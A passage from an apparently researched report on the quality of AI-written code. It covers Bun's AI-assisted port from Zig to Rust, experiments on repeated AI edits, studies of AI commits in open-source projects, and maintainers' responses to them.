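By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, an "assert" check in Zig runs in every version of the program, while the Rust check that replaced it is left out of the version that users receive. One of these checks also added a file to the records Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. Without that step, live updating broke for some projects. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have thought the translation was faithful, and the developers' own debugging version worked normally.

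Another fault came from a placeholder that nobody replaced before the merge. An agent had set the size of part of a table of file names to 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. The placeholder lowered the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The smaller table also made it possible to trigger an old counting mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The resulting failure required both the old mistake and the new stand-in. A check in Rust limited the damage by stopping the program. The Zig version for macOS and Linux left out such checks and could have written past the end of the table.

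Sumner also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed. That is many more than the 19 new ones, but users had had far longer to find the old bugs, and some of the fixes came from ordinary work after the merge. The clearest improvement was in memory leaks. When Sumner had Bun package the same project 2,000 times, the last Zig version ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version about 0.6. The team had tried to fix this leak in Zig but had not felt confident enough to merge the fix.

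### The record in use

Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. It started 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner wrote that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked whether Claude Code was using the Rust version and found the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy.

Prisma, a company outside Anthropic that hosts programs for developers, had found that the Zig version leaked memory and that connections didn't recover after a paused machine resumed. It tested a preview of the Rust version for the same problems, got good results, and launched a public trial of its service on it. Prisma's tests checked the reliability that the rewrite was meant to improve, which Bun's own test suite mostly did not.

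The stable release slipped repeatedly, from 7 July to 20 August. Shortly before it came out, Piirainen noted that Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests and that its bot had made 15,800 commits in a month, compared with Sumner's 790. Some users had lost patience with how the team worked. In *I've Given Up on Bun*, Hulk in Public objected to the development process, not to either language. *Buz* is an experimental version of Bun that continues from the Zig code.

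*Bun 1.4* (Sumner et al., 2026) announced more than 2,900 fixes since version 1.3 and 1,517 more passing tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. It also reported that Claude Code's use of processor time had fallen by half, but attributed this to changes in memory management and the JavaScript engine. The announcement covers all changes since 1.3, not just the move from Zig to Rust. No equally well-staffed team kept improving the Zig version, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from Rust.

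The software developer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, was impressed that AI had written a million lines and then refined them into a program that runs reliably on millions of machines. Dix rejected the argument that this was unimpressive because the AI had the old version to compare against. The old version did make the work easier, though, as GCC had for Carlini's agents.

*Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026), published fifteen days after the stable release, lists 202 more fixes. At least eight were for faults that first appeared in 1.4.0, such as some network requests timing out too early and some downloads that could lose their last part. Version 1.4.0 also contained many new features, so the translation probably didn't cause all of these faults.

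*Bun v1.4.2* (2026), released the next day, fixed two bugs that 1.4.1 had introduced. One could make Bun produce programs that ran but calculated wrong values. The October release added 166 more fixes. These totals show that the team fixes bugs quickly, but not whether the number of remaining bugs is falling, because nobody knows how many new ones are being introduced.

The October release also included a type checker, a tool that finds mismatched data in TypeScript programs before they run. The team had ported it from Microsoft's version, and it passed all 51,210 official tests. Sumner (2026) wrote in *Bun v1.4.3* that "conformance tests aren't enough" for something so complex. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects and required the new checker to report the same errors in them as Microsoft's, on the same lines and in the same columns.

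## Experiments in which AI edits the same work again and again

Bun, the C compiler and OpenAI's product each had only one history, so nobody can say how they would have turned out if people had written the code. In an experiment, researchers can have a model edit the same document a hundred times, or have it start the same task from two versions of a codebase. But most of these experiments are less realistic because they leave out the people, visible tests and cleaning agents that kept those projects in order.

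### What a steady loss would add up to

If each edit to a document preserves 99% of what earlier edits left intact, 0.99ⁿ of the original remains after *n* edits. A reader might not notice the damage from one edit, but only about 61% of the original remains after 50 edits, and about 37% after 100.

This calculation assumes that every edit does the same proportion of damage and that nobody repairs it. If the first few edits ruin the fragile parts and later ones leave the rest alone, the losses will slow. If later editors fix what they find, the damage may level off, as the number of flaws in a codebase does when developers fix them as fast as new ones appear.

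### Documents changed and changed back

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such losses without anyone marking the results by pairing each edit with one that reverses it. In one pair, a model splits the accounts of the non-profit Hack Club into a separate file for each kind of expense. Then, in a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference from it is damage.

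The researchers prepared 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including cooking, crystallography and sheet music. Each set included a real starting document of a few pages and related files that the model didn't need. A program for each field compared facts instead of wording. In a recipe, 0.2 kg of butter counted the same as 200 g, but 800 g lowered the score by many points.

Nineteen models each made 20 edits to a document, ten changes and ten reversals. Their final scores averaged about 50 out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 80.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.1 and GPT-5.4 at 71.5. A steady loss of 1% per edit would give a score of about 82, close to Gemini's.

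Laban and colleagues also ran some models for 100 edits. The table compares GPT-5.4's scores with what they would be if the model steadily lost 1% per edit, or if it kept losing nearly 3% per edit, as it did over its first two edits.

| Edits | Steady loss of 1% | Steady loss at GPT-5.4's first rate | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 75 | 80 |
| 20 | 82 | 56 | 73 |
| 50 | 61 | 23 | 66 |
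| 100 | 37 | 5 | 59 |

The losses slowed but didn't stop. GPT-5.4 lost about 1.6% per edit over the first 20 edits and less than 0.3% per edit over the next 80.

Part of the slowing may come from averaging different documents. If half of all documents lost 6% with every edit and the other half lost nothing, the average would fall by 3% at the first edit and level off near 50%, although the vulnerable documents would keep losing 6% per edit until almost nothing was left. The real documents did differ this much. Python code survived 20 edits almost unharmed with 17 of the 19 models, but even with Gemini, documents in only 11 of the 52 fields did. The longer runs also repeated the same five to ten tasks, so a document that had survived a task once may have been likely to survive it again.

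About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points, rather than from small, even losses at each edit. Many other round trips were nearly perfect. GPT-5.4 had at least one of these large failures in 55% of its runs. Someone who spot-checked a few edits would therefore probably see good work. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader might notice from the length alone, while the strongest mostly left content in place but made it wrong.

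Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and 60 on documents of 10,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower, at 68, when it had tools for reading files, writing files and running code than when it didn't, though the researchers used only a basic set-up.

These numbers come from experiments in which models rewrote documents unattended. Many of the tasks required reorganising a whole document, which was harder for the models than making local changes, and nothing alerted a model when it broke something. An agent fixing an invoice date, by contrast, edits only a few lines and can run the tests to check for mistakes.

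### Text that drifts towards a model's habits

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts written by people along chains of 50 steps, as in the children's game where each player whispers a sentence to the next. Each chain used one of six language models and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At every step, the model received only the instruction and the latest version of the text. The researchers ran five chains for each combination of text, model and instruction, or 1,800 in total.

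The researchers tracked each text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is 1, the differences between the original texts remain, and if *s* is 0, every text ends up the same. With *s* at 0.2, two texts whose reading difficulty started five school years apart would end one year apart. When *s* is between −1 and 1, repeated chains move towards a fixed value, *I*/(1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor.

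In these experiments, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor, though some were weak. The pull was weakest when models rephrased texts and strongest when they continued them. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing. The change in length depended on the model, with GPT-3.5 making texts shorter on average and GPT-4o mini making them longer. Results after the first step did not reliably predict those after the last. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but more toxic by the ninth.

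Drift of this kind can stop by itself, but only once the texts have lost much of what made them different. That loss is welcome when the property is toxicity, but in a literature or an encyclopedia it would reduce diversity, and nobody could detect this by comparing one version with the next. However, the models in the experiment were small or are now old, and the four properties don't show whether the texts kept their facts. Asking a model to take inspiration from a text also permits it to change the text.

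### Agents that extend their own programs

Python code survived the document experiment better than anything else, but code can keep all its content and still become harder to work with. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs over 196 stages, with three to eight stages per program. At each stage, an agent started a new session with only the existing code and the next set of requirements. One program, which searches source code, starts with Python files, must handle JavaScript and C++ at the second stage, and later adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version has to undo them at the second stage.

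None of the 15 models got any program through all its stages without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. This measure is strict because each stage includes the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. But even counting only the tests of each stage's main features, the average success rate fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last.

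The code also got worse. Orlanski and colleagues measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity contained in its most complicated functions, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly by writing nearly identical code for each of seven options.

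The researchers also measured 473 Python repositories written largely by people. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, against 0.34 and 0.19 in the repositories. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the repositories, but about five times more slowly per step than in the agents' code. The steps aren't equivalent, though, because each stage of the agents' work adds a whole feature to a young program, while a commit may change a few lines of a mature one.

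Telling models to avoid a list of common kinds of slop helped at the start. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, though it also passed fewer stages, 9.2% instead of 14.8%. Most models' code still got worse from stage to stage, but GPT-5.4's improved between the first stage and the last. The experiment had no cleaning agents like those at OpenAI, so it shows how fast disorder builds up when no session is assigned to remove it.

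Repeated revision can also weaken security. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten short pieces of C and Java code in which neither experts nor automatic tools had found a security flaw. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, without human review or correction between rounds. The average number of flaws was 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. By these averages the growth slowed, although the paper describes it as accelerating.

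Requests for new features led to 158 flaws in total, and requests for better security led to 38. About a quarter of the security revisions made the code safer, mostly in the first three rounds, but later ones introduced subtler flaws. In one series of revisions, the researchers asked only for general improvements, and by the second round the model had removed the protection that stops an attacker's text from running as a database command.

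The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers kept asking for improvements whether or not the code needed any. Adding features also makes a program longer, which creates more places for flaws. The results are a good reason to avoid having AI revise code repeatedly without review, but they provide little evidence about how often current agents weaken code that somebody reviews.

### The same task from two starting points

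An agent's success rate may fall over a series of tasks because of earlier AI work or because the later tasks are harder. To separate these explanations, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, 2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice. The agent started once from code that contained the developers' own earlier changes and once from code that contained its own attempts at those changes.

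Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, across 1,996 pairs of runs with five coding systems and two models. The gap appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. It grew to 14 points when success also required passing every test from the earlier tasks.

Nearly all of this loss came from mistakes already in the starting code. Two-thirds of the agent-made starting points failed at least one earlier test, and agents passed every test on only 1.9% of the later tasks that began from them. In the python_unidiff project, for example, an agent wrote code in the first task that split input into lines incorrectly, then reused that code in the second. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' version.

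The disadvantage disappeared when the agents' earlier code passed all its tests and hadn't already solved the next task. In these cases, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', a difference that could be due to chance.

Errors therefore persisted with almost no repair, but the agents had little chance to fix them. The tests were hidden, and nobody told an agent that its earlier work had failed. The Genesis agents, by contrast, could rerun their test pages and eventually fixed every page they had broken. An inherited fault seems to last mainly because nothing alerts the next agent to it.

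In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring result about code that passes its tests. They removed the contents of some functions from real projects, had agents write them again, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. They then gave the same follow-up task to an agent working on the human code and another working on the rewritten code.

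Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human code in 12 of 16 comparisons (four models on four sets of tasks). The largest gap was 13.1 points. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64% of those it was the attempt built on human code. The gap was about twice as large for follow-up tasks that reorganised code as for bug fixes.

The best predictors of the failures were small differences in how the rewritten functions checked their input and handled errors. For example, an original function might stop with an error when it receives an empty file, while the agent's version returns nothing and reports no error. Both might pass the existing tests, but a later change that relies on the error would work only with the original. Longer or more complex code generally didn't explain the failures.

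The two studies disagree about whether passing the tests is enough. Patel and colleagues used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and based some comparisons on very few tasks. Their follow-up tasks came from the projects' real histories, so developers had written the descriptions and tests with the human code in mind. Pan and colleagues checked that their later tasks didn't depend on the details of the developers' solutions, but most of their projects were small (the median was 1,744 lines), and a larger program has more places where an untested difference could matter. Neither study followed an agent beyond its third task.

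### One handover between people

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 151 human programmers, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some added a feature to a Java program that finds recipes, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 others each extended a randomly assigned finished version without AI.

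The second group took a median of 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The quality of the final code didn't differ significantly either, as scored by a tool that looks for features known to make code hard to understand. AI had sped up the first developers, with no measurable harm to the second group's speed or code quality.

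This result fits the others better than it first appears. Borg and colleagues discarded any first-phase version that failed its acceptance tests, and agents in the experiment by Pan and colleagues also had no trouble with code that passed. Borg's experiment also involved people in both phases. One participant with 30 years' experience said they had to keep steering the assistant away from outdated or careless solutions, and the second developer could tidy up whatever was left. In the experiments with repeated edits, nobody steered the AI or tidied up after it.

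The trial also involved only one handover, and it was too small to detect a modest effect. Its results are compatible with AI-assisted code saving the next developer 90 minutes or taking them 38 minutes longer. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover made the next change take 5% longer. A trial of this size would almost certainly miss that, yet after 20 handovers a change would take about 2.7 times as long. The trial's results don't suggest that such a slowdown exists, but they can't rule it out.

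The trial's participants worked in late 2024, before agents that carry out whole tasks were common, and mostly used assistants that suggested code or answered questions. A similar trial would be much more informative if it used today's agents and included several handovers, with developers reviewing the code in between.

### Whether newer models lose less each time

The loss per edit on documents has shrunk quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, an average loss of about 9% per edit. GPT-5.4, a model 16 months newer, scored 71.5, an average loss of about 1.7%. Laban and colleagues tested no model released after March 2026, so the best current models may well lose less than Gemini's 1% per edit. Even a loss of 0.1% per edit would leave 95% of a document after 50 edits and 37% after 1,000, if the rate stayed constant and nobody repaired the damage.

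Results for code are less clear. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page lists results for newer models on the 36 programs that agents build in stages. GPT-6 Astra passed every test at 16.3% of stages, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5, a gain of three stages out of 196. The gain was larger on tests of the main features, which Claude Opus 5.5 passed at 74% of stages, compared with 67% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-6 Astra's code was also half as verbose as GPT-5.5's, and slightly less verbose than the average human repository. Its complexity was no more evenly spread, with an erosion score of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5 and 0.34 for the repositories. These figures are averages over all stages, so they can't show whether quality now declines more slowly. A model that wrote a cleaner first version, which then deteriorated as fast as before, would also have a better average.

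A model's effort setting also makes a difference. Those GPT-6 Astra results came from a high setting, which cost $3.87 per stage. At a medium setting, which cost $1.33, erosion rose to 0.70, but the model still passed 14.8% of stages. A team that compared only test results would have little reason to pay more for the high setting, even though it left the code in better order.

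## AI commits in open-source projects

Open-source projects let anyone read their code and propose changes to it, and most keep a public record of every commit. Researchers can therefore follow AI-written code after maintainers, who manage a project and decide what to merge, accept it and others build on it. But researchers first have to find that code, and their methods produce very different estimates of how much there is.

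### How much of the code AI writes

Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code, starting with functions that people wrote in 2018, before capable coding models existed. One model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. This produced pairs of functions that did the same job, one by a person and one by AI. Given an AI function and a human one that it had not seen before, an early version of the classifier rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. In the final study, they applied the method to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers.

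This method doesn't depend on programmers disclosing their use of AI. Its main weakness is that programmers' habits change, so it might classify code as AI-written when a person who has picked up an AI tool's style wrote it. The researchers added some human-written functions from 2022 and 2024 to the training examples to reduce this problem.

Other counts rely on the labels that coding agents often add to their work, such as a line in the commit that names the tool as a co-author. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted pull requests with such co-authors in repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical. Their share rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

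RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* examined about 24,000 commits to 15 widely used projects in the first half of 2026 and found that fewer than 1% carried an AI label. Two projects accounted for 73% of the labelled commits, and almost half of the projects had none.

Counts of labels can only give a minimum, because code that a developer copies from a chat window looks like the developer's own. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work. If contributors to RedMonk's 15 projects disclosed it as rarely, a labelled share of 1% would mean a true share of about 7%. The regular developers of those projects are probably more open about using AI than people who submit poor work, so the true share could well be lower.

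The counts also cover different things. The 29% estimate includes all kinds of Python code, even one-person hobby projects. RedMonk chose projects that much other software depends on, and favoured ones written in C. The figure of more than 40% for all of GitHub in September 2026 is for pull requests, some of which maintainers never merge. AI can therefore write a large share of public code while its visible share in the most critical projects stays small.

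### What labelled commits leave behind

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 commits labelled as coming from one of five AI tools (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) to find out how many flaws they introduced and how many of those flaws lasted. The commits came from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity.

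For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis on the changed files immediately before and after it. A warning counted as introduced if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it disappeared. New lines push old ones further down a file, so the researchers matched warnings by type, wording and approximate position. Finally, they searched the latest version of the repository for each introduced flaw, using the type of warning and the surrounding code.

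They found that the commits had introduced 484,366 flaws. Of these, 89.3% were *code smells*, features that make code harder to understand or to change without breaking it, such as an unused variable. Another 6.0% could make a program fail, and 4.7% were possible security problems.

About 91% of the commits introduced no flaw that the tools could detect, and the remaining 9% introduced an average of 17.5 each. All 28,931 flaws that could make a program fail came from just 1,650 commits, or about one in 180. A maintainer who spot-checked a few AI commits would therefore probably find nothing wrong. The document experiment by Laban and colleagues showed a similar pattern, with a few bad edits doing most of the damage.

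Most of these more serious flaws were names that the code used but never defined. In Intel's librealsense, software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number in a test program with a named constant that it did not define. The test program crashed, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The method slightly favours the commits, because a fixed warning could count anywhere in a file, but a new one counted only if it was on a changed line. For example, if an agent deleted the last line that used a variable, the new unused-variable warning would not count against it.

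Of the flaws that the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The share hardly depended on age.

| Time since the commit | Flaws traced | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Nearly four-fifths of the newest flaws were already gone, but more than a fifth of the oldest were still there. Far fewer of the oldest would be left if developers removed a steady fraction of the remaining flaws each month, so flaws seem either to disappear quickly or to stay for a long time. In the document editor Stirling-PDF, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it, because a linter had flagged it. In another project, a network request with no time limit that Devin added in December 2024 was still there when the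 study ended. Lopopolo used the same mistake as an example of what a linter can prevent.

The age groups contain different projects and tools, so this pattern is only suggestive. The study also counted a flaw as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the flaws were real, and in about 85% of cases the method had correctly identified whether a flaw survived.

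### What human code would show

A survival rate of 22.7% is hard to interpret without a rate for human code, which Liu and colleagues don't give. They had no reliable way to identify purely human commits, because an unlabelled commit may also contain AI code. Earlier research they cite found that code smells in human-written programs often last a long time too. Their study shows that many flaws in AI commits persist, but not whether these flaws are more common or last longer than those in human code.

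Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, used older code as a human baseline. They collected functions and files whose comments credited an AI tool, most often ChatGPT, and compared each with code of similar length, in the same language and repository, from before the project's first known use of AI.

A tool that looks for defects and security problems raised 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.6 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal. Duplicated lines made up 14% of the AI code and 28% of the human code. This may not conflict with the repeated functions in Carlini's compiler, because a tool that looks for copied text can miss two functions that do the same job with different code. For example, it might not count the online shop's thirty time-conversion functions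 as duplicates.

AI and human code differed little in the first week after a commit, but over 30 and 90 days developers changed the AI-related files more often, and more people took part. These extra changes were concentrated in a minority of commits. They may be a sign of hidden flaws in the AI code, but they may also be due to how Mao and colleagues chose the human code. They took it from periods when a project had nearly stopped growing, and code in such a project would probably need fewer changes whoever wrote it.

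### Comparing projects before and after they adopt AI

Studies of individual commits can miss changes in the codebase as a whole. *Difference-in-differences* is a method that estimates an effect by comparing the change in adopters with the change in similar non-adopters. Suppose a project has 100 static analysis warnings when it adopts an AI tool and 150 a year later, while similar projects without the tool go from 100 to 115. The adopter would presumably have reached about 115 anyway. On a logarithmic scale, which turns ratios into differences, the estimated effect is

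(log 150 − log 100) − (log 115 − log 100) = log(150/115)

The ratio 150/115 is about 1.30, so the tool appears to have raised the number of warnings by 30%.

The calculation depends on the assumption that, without the tool, adopters would have followed the same trend as non-adopters. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. Similar trends make the assumption more believable but don't prove it.

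*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the AI code editor Cursor. The study counted 806 repositories containing Cursor configuration files as adopters and matched them with 1,380 repositories that had similar histories. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high.

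These are totals for the whole codebase, so a project that grows faster will usually have more warnings and more complexity even if its code is no worse than before. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, which tracked how size, speed and quality changed together from month to month. Size accounted for most of the variation in both measures. Once the model adjusted for size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%.

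The 30% and 41% increases therefore seem to come mostly from writing more code, and to a smaller extent from writing more complicated code. The extra code still matters because somebody has to maintain it, but a team that got 30% more useful features along with 30% more warnings might consider that a fair trade.

The second model also suggested that complexity slows later work, but complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed, and it rose far less. He and colleagues also think that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. A configuration file shows that somebody set up the tool but can't show whether anyone kept using it.

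The comparison has other weaknesses. Many of the non-adopters probably used other AI tools, so the results compare Cursor with ordinary practice at the time rather than with work done without AI. A team may also adopt a new tool because it is about to start a large piece of work, and matching projects on past activity doesn't account for such plans. Most of the adopting projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

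*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same method to study agents that open their own pull requests. Most of the 518 projects adopted agents in mid-2025. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%, but the change in speed depended on whether a project had already used an AI code editor.

| Change after adopting agents | 401 projects with no earlier AI editor | 117 projects with an earlier AI editor |
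|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (could be chance) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (could be chance) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the projects new to AI, output increased enough that growth may explain much of the rise in warnings and complexity. Growth is a less likely explanation for the other projects, where complexity rose although developers added no more lines than before. However, complexity in those projects had begun to diverge from the comparison group two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agents may have contributed. The comparison group also had only 73 projects.

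### Agents compared with people and with one another

Individual agent contributions look better than these totals might suggest. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, 33,596 by five agents and 4,027 by people in repositories that also had agent pull requests. Kraishan checked the merged pull requests for reversals over the next 90 days.

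| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reversed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin clearly differed from people, in opposite directions. Codex wrote about two-thirds of the agent pull requests, so an average for "AI" in these data would mostly describe Codex. People also choose which agent gets each job, and Codex may have received easier ones.

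The measure of reversals is rough. Kraishan looked for commits that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a message typical of a reversal. Some of these commits may have undone somebody else's change to the same file, and the count leaves out cases where a developer rewrote bad code without such a message.

Agent pull requests were also less likely than human ones to contain a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written directly into the code (2.9% compared with 4.6%). Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there were more places where such a pattern could appear.

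*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones in popular Python projects. It found that the agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, though most of the differences could be due to chance. The agents mainly did repetitive, well-defined work.

These results are compatible with a rise in the total number of flaws. If agents raise the number of changes by 36%, as Agarwal and colleagues found in projects new to AI, a project gains warnings 36% faster even if each change is as good as before, and a study that compared individual pull requests would not detect the increase.

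### Projects that give agents written rules

Some projects store instructions for AI tools in their repositories, such as coding standards or a list of things an agent must never do. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these projects fared better. It divides the projects from the study of agents into those with and without such files, and repeats the calculations for each group.

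Among projects that had not used an AI editor before, complexity rose by 53% in those without files of written rules and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% without the files and by 14% with them. Commits rose by 38% and 28% respectively, so the projects with written rules still got much of the additional speed.

The timing makes it doubtful that a few pages of instructions halve the damage. Only 3.8% of the projects with instruction files in this comparison had saved their first one before the month they adopted agents. The rest added theirs at about the same time or later, sometimes perhaps because the agents' work had been disappointing. Projects with instruction files were also much more popular, and may have had stricter reviewers or better models.

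A rough calculation from the published margins of error, treating the two groups as independent, suggests that the gap in complexity could easily be due to chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test. Writing the rules takes little effort, so a team may reasonably try them before the evidence is settled.

Rules also need upkeep. In a separate sample of 441 company repositories, the same researchers found that developers never changed 73.8% of these files after first saving them. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, by contrast, had an agent look for outdated documents.

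### How maintainers have responded

The repository studies mostly examine code that maintainers accepted. Maintainers also spend time on contributions they reject, and agents have made it very easy to send more of them. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, reports that over a year, outsiders who would once have reported a problem began sending finished pull requests, and security reports often came with an AI-written fix. Neil suspects that many of these contributors don't use the software and want a GitHub profile that impresses employers.

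Some contributors to Apache DataFusion, a system for querying data, opened more than ten pull requests in a day, so the project limited how many each person could have open. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), a maintainer's account, adds that review comments often received what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. Lamb could give the same comments directly to an agent, so a person who merely passes them on only adds work.

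Other projects have banned AI contributions. The website Open Source Says No listed 22 such projects on 11 November 2026, including the browser engine Servo, the photo manager immich and the operating system Redox OS. The search engine Meilisearch applies its ban to outside contributions, while stb, a collection of small C libraries, also refuses bug reports analyzed with AI.

A ban on AI contributions is hard to enforce. Maintainers in Vanderose's study rejected some pull requests because they failed to build, and others only because they looked like AI work to them. A ban also gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI. If many do, the share of code labelled as AI-written will fall even if the true share rises, and maintainers and researchers will know less about where the code came from.

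Disclosure rules allow AI but ask contributors to say when they used it. The Linux kernel project asks them to name the tool in the commit and holds the person who submits the code responsible for it. Smith (2026), in *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*, contrasts this approach with a crackdown by Reddit's largest open-source community on AI-generated projects, and argues that quality and accountability matter more than which tools a developer used. Disclosure helps reviewers decide how closely to check a contribution, but it doesn't give them more time to do so.

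Some projects have instead removed the rewards for poor submissions or limited who can submit. In 2026 curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty, which had paid people for reporting security flaws. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict pull requests to people they have already added to a project. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that such limits reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool, had spent about two years making useful contributions and becoming a maintainer. A limit on outsiders would not have stopped the malicious release, because it came from a trusted account.

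The number of pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop peaked in May 2026, according to Vanderose. The new limits may have contributed to the decline, but contributors may also have had better models by then, or maintainers may have stopped flagging the pull requests they closed. AI World found that maintainers of critical projects were rejecting a smaller share of pull requests than before, even as agents opened more of them. Better submissions still take time to review, and many of these projects have one or two volunteer maintainers.

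In October, Lamb still felt overwhelmed. Lamb had once prioritized new contributors, because the project needed programmers and teaching people was an investment in its community. Lamb now plans to focus on pull requests from people who use the software, and thinks beginners can learn faster from AI tools than from a tired maintainer.

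## AI-written code in company systems

Companies keep most of their code private, so outsiders learn about it mainly from executives' announcements and from the few firms that share their records with researchers. The best-known figure is from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next '26*, an April 2026 post on the company's blog, that 75% of its new code was AI-generated and "approved by engineers". The share had been 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor.

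### What counts as AI-generated

Executives use different terms to describe how much of their companies' code AI writes. In February 2026 Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company, told investors that about half of its code was "written by agents", as The Stack reported. An agent carries out a whole task. Snap says 65% of its new code is "AI-generated", which could also cover code from a tool that completes a line somebody has started to type. Meta's target for 2026 is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If every engineer committed the same amount, Meta could meet that target with AI writing only about half of its code.

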